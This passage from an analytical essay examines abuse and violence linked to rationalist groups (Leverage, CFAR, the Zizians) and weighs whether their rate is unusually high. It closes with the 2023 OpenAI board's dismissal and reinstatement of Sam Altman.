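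It is hard to say whether the movement has since become safer for women, because a rise in complaints could reflect more misconduct or a greater willingness to report it. Repeating the same anonymous survey every year, and including women who have left, would help separate the two.

### Leverage, MIRI and CFAR

Leverage Research began as an attempt to build a complete theory of the human mind, which its staff hoped to use to improve the world. According to Ozy Brennan's 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, members used "Connection Theory" to chart how their goals and beliefs were linked. They also practised "belief reporting", which meant resolving to tell the truth and then saying what they "really" believed. Someone who was briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them, and end the relationship as a result.

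When the theory proved incomplete, some researchers turned to bodywork and then to the occult. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions, and they called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Later, some groups within Leverage had to consider one another's beliefs about demons even when deciding whose turn it was to fetch the groceries. Leverage then broke into factions, which fought one another with occult rituals.

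Zoe Curzi, a former member, made much of this public in an October 2021 essay, which also described psychological symptoms that lasted long after she left. Leverage, whose original team had broken up in 2019, commissioned an inquiry. Days after Curzi's essay, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, published a similar account of MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Taylor had a psychotic episode in 2017, during which she believed she had destroyed much of the world with demonic powers. She thought secrecy at work and constant talk of imminent catastrophe had contributed to it.

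Other people who had been there disputed the comparison with Leverage, and Scott Alexander put more of the blame on a circle of friends outside both organisations. Taylor knows best what she experienced, but no one, including her, can say whether she would have fallen ill in a different job. Brennan thinks CFAR never came close to Leverage, although it sometimes blurred the lines between teaching, management and therapy. CFAR tried out most new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that did not seem to help, whereas a session at Leverage could last six hours.

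### The Zizians

Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for a small group around Jack LaSota, who blogged as Ziz. Its members appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges in 3 states*, a February 2026 Associated Press survey of the cases. LaSota came to the Bay Area as a rationalist but turned against the community's main institutions. In 2019, police arrested her and others at a protest outside a CFAR event.

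News reports usually link the Zizians to six deaths, but two of the dead were members of the group shot by people outside it. Readers can easily mistake the figure for six murders by Zizians.

| Deaths | How they happened | Who faces charges |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, a member, 2022 | Curtis Lind, her landlord in Vallejo, California, shot her during an attack on him | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham |
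| Richard and Rita Zajko, December 2022 | Someone shot them at home in Pennsylvania | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko |
| Curtis Lind, 17 January 2025 | Someone killed him before he could testify about the 2022 attack | Maximilian Snyder |
| David Maland, a border patrol agent, 20 January 2025 | Shot after a traffic stop in Vermont | Teresa Youngblut |
| Felix Bauckholt, a member, 20 January 2025 | Another agent shot Bauckholt in the same exchange | Nobody |

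Courthouse News reports that prosecutors say Borhanian, Dao and Leatham were facing eviction from the lot where they lived in converted box trucks. The attack on Lind shattered part of his skull, and somebody ran a samurai sword through his body. California prosecutors charged Dao and Leatham with attempting to murder Lind and with murdering Borhanian, on the theory that they caused her death by attacking Lind first, according to The Independent. Dao pleaded not guilty, and the court entered the same plea for Leatham. By February 2026 their trial had been postponed several times, and Dao's lawyer said the proceedings were suspended for competency hearings.

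Snyder pleaded not guilty to killing Lind. Hopkins reported in March 2025 that prosecutors allege he did it to stop Lind from testifying. The main public link between that case and the one in Vermont is a marriage licence application. Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025) reports that Snyder and Youngblut applied in Washington state two months before the killings.

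Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. In a July 2026 filing, her lawyer told the court that there were "reasons to question the accuracy and forthrightness" of the officers' accounts (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). The defence had waited 18 months for the government's evidence and received little of it. Her lawyer also feared that officers might delete recordings from their private phones (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence in border patrol agent*). A hearing that September was the first in more than a year. The judge, Christina Reiss, said she would no longer leave the exchange of evidence unsupervised and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

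The newest case is in Pennsylvania, where prosecutors charged Zajko in June 2026 with two counts of first-degree murder and with conspiracy. Keays (2026), in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*, quotes the prosecutor, Tanner Rouse, as "very certain" that she was in the house and arranged the deaths. Rouse did not know whether Zajko had fired the gun or who else had taken part. In a 2025 letter to the media, Zajko wrote, "I didn't murder my parents."

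Police in Maryland arrested LaSota, Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, in February 2025, after a landowner found them living in trucks. The state charged them with trespassing, gun and drug offences. One member of the group was released on bail a year later (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026, *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity*). LaSota also faces a federal charge of being an armed fugitive and will represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). None of her Maryland charges is for a killing.

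### Brennan's explanation

Brennan spoke to ten people who had been associated with such groups, including Leverage, the Zizians and Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp whose leader had a lot of control over its members. Brennan also interviewed people who remembered the community's early years. Brennan is a rationalist and knew many of the interviewees well, including former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. They trusted Brennan because of these ties, but the sample was therefore drawn from Brennan's own acquaintances.

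In this explanation, Yudkowsky's Sequences seemed to promise that people could learn an art of thinking better and use it to solve their own problems and help decide humanity's future. This appeals most to people whose lives are going badly. They arrive in an expensive city, find that the community has few techniques beyond basic statistics and ordinary therapy, and keep looking for someone who has the real secret. Taylor told Brennan that such people "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".

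Rationalists also admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, even when that breaks the usual rules. A mistaken theory of psychology can do much more harm when housemates use it to decide how to treat each other than when people only discuss it in a seminar.

Isolation then removes the people who might object. Leverage's researchers lived together, mostly dated one another and relied on the organisation for meals, transport and help with their mail. Anyone who quit could lose their job, home, partner and therapist in the same week. Leverage also kept its groups' research secret from one another, so the saner groups could not act as a check on the others. In Black Lotus, when a follower objected to something the leader had done, the leader would consult several others. If three thought he was wrong and one thought he was right, he sent the one who agreed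 with him to talk to the objector.

The last factor is the belief that the stakes are enormous. People who expect AI to end the world may find it hard to care about being a nurse or a novelist, but most people can't get a job in AI safety. Some respond by attaching themselves to any project that claims to help. Others spend their days trying to repair their own minds, because they think their depression or procrastination is keeping them from preventing extinction.

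The best evidence for part of this account comes from groups that shared the beliefs but turned out differently. Residents of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, also thought the future depended on them. Mike Blume, a resident, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the rationalists, and Brennan writes that the community helped him learn real skills and reach a more stable life. Within Leverage, a team developing a cryptocurrency was healthier than the teams that spent ten hours at a time analysing one another. High stakes and shared housing therefore did not by themselves ruin a group. Brennan thinks the difference was whether members had a practical task at which they could visibly succeed or fail.

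The same comparison has other possible explanations. Quarrels may lead members of a group that is falling apart to start having ten-hour conversations, rather than the other way round. The interviewees also knew how each group had ended, which could easily have affected what they remembered.

Brennan's account is weakest for the Zizians. Brennan admits that anything said about their internal life is speculative, since there are no former members to interview, but still attributes the violence to an obscure version of decision theory under which people should always escalate when threatened. The defendants deny several of the acts explained this way. Brennan cites Snyder, who seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, as evidence that ideas alone can lead to violence. That would be strong evidence if a court found that Snyder killed Lind and did so for the reason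 Brennan gives, but prosecutors allege that the motive was to silence a witness, which can be explained without decision theory.

Brennan recommends keeping work, housing and therapy separate, having friends outside the community, and ruling out some acts, such as murder, however good the argument for them looks. The advice is sensible, but nobody has the authority to impose it on private households in Berkeley, and nobody has measured whether newcomers follow it.

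### Is the rate high?

One of Brennan's interviewees offered a simpler explanation. Abusive workplaces, rape and even murder happen everywhere, and rationalists may just be "more interestingly dysfunctional" than other people. On this view, any movement with thousands of young members will produce a few dysfunctional groups, and magazines write about the ones with unusual ideas about things like demons and decision theory.

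To show that the rate is high, a critic would first need to count the groups that seriously harmed someone over a fixed period, using a rule chosen in advance. The critic would then divide that count by the number of people involved, or by the number of groups that could have done so in that period, including all the houses, camps, start-ups and research teams that nobody wrote about. Finally, the critic would need to calculate the same rate in the same way for a comparison group, such as young graduates who move to the Bay Area to join start-ups or meditation centres.

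Brennan estimates that the rationalists have hosted "perhaps half a dozen" small groups with very strange beliefs. Some of those groups seem to have harmed nobody, but the article names three that did. Calculating a rate of harmful groups would also require the size of the community, which is even less certain because it depends on who counts as a member. Han, a reader who never joined, thinks the community is turning into a fandom rather than a cult. There may be tens of thousands of members if readers like Han count, or a few thousand if the count is limited to people who live or work with other rationalists.

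Three harmful groups among 50,000 rationalists would be a rate of 6 per 100,000 people. Six groups among 5,000 would be 120 per 100,000, twenty times as high. Both rates are guesses, and there is no comparable figure for any other community. Rationalists also publish long essays about their own worst experiences, so journalists can easily find their failures. If outsiders heard about every harmful group among rationalists but only one in ten among other young people, equal rates would appear to differ by a factor of ten.

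Whether the number of killings is unusually high depends on the comparison group. The United States has roughly five homicides a year for every 100,000 people, so 10,000 average Americans would commit about 7.5 in fifteen years. Prosecutors accuse Zizians of killing four people outside the group, which is fewer than 7.5. But graduates in professional jobs kill far less often than the average American. If their rate were a tenth of the national one, 10,000 of them would be expected to commit about 0.75 homicides in fifteen years, and four would look high.

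But if the prosecutors are right, the four killings all came from one small circle of people who knew one another. They are closer to a single event than to four independent ones, and nobody can estimate a rate from a single event. Defenders who say "every movement has groups like this" are also making a claim about rates, and they have no more data for it than the critics have for theirs.

### The OpenAI board

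The removal of Sam Altman is a different kind of case, in which people with ties to effective altruism used formal power over a frontier lab. In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Its six members were Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On 17 November the last four dismissed Altman as chief executive, announcing only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back in less than a week.

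Many people immediately blamed effective altruism for Altman's removal. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. The other two directors who voted to remove him, OpenAI's chief scientist Sutskever and D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, had no comparable ties to the movement. Toner and McCauley's votes were necessary but not sufficient, because a majority took four.

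The directors' stated reasons were mostly about honesty. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. He had also tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent the other three a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of its evidence came from another executive, and Sutskever had not checked all of it himself.

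OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the company announced that the old board had acted because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published a summary but withheld the full report, as Effective Ventures had done with its own investigation. The summary fits the directors' accounts fairly well, although losing trust in a chief executive is also a safety problem if directors cannot rely on what he says about safety procedures.

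Sutskever's testimony is the best evidence for suspecting a factional motive. He said that in the days after the dismissal the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner has denied this. Even by Sutskever's account, the idea came up after the vote, so it does not explain why the four directors dismissed Altman.

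The board's judgement is easier to criticise than its motives. It gave the staff almost no explanation and does not seem to have expected them to side with Altman, even though many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. Still, two board members with backgrounds in effective altruism voted to remove one of the industry's most powerful executives, which is evidence against the claim that such people are too close to AI companies to oppose them.

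Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. OpenAI appointed new directors, tightened its rules on conflicts of interest and set up a hotline for whistleblowers. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Two months later Jan Leike, who co-led with Sutskever the team working on how to control superintelligent AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team.
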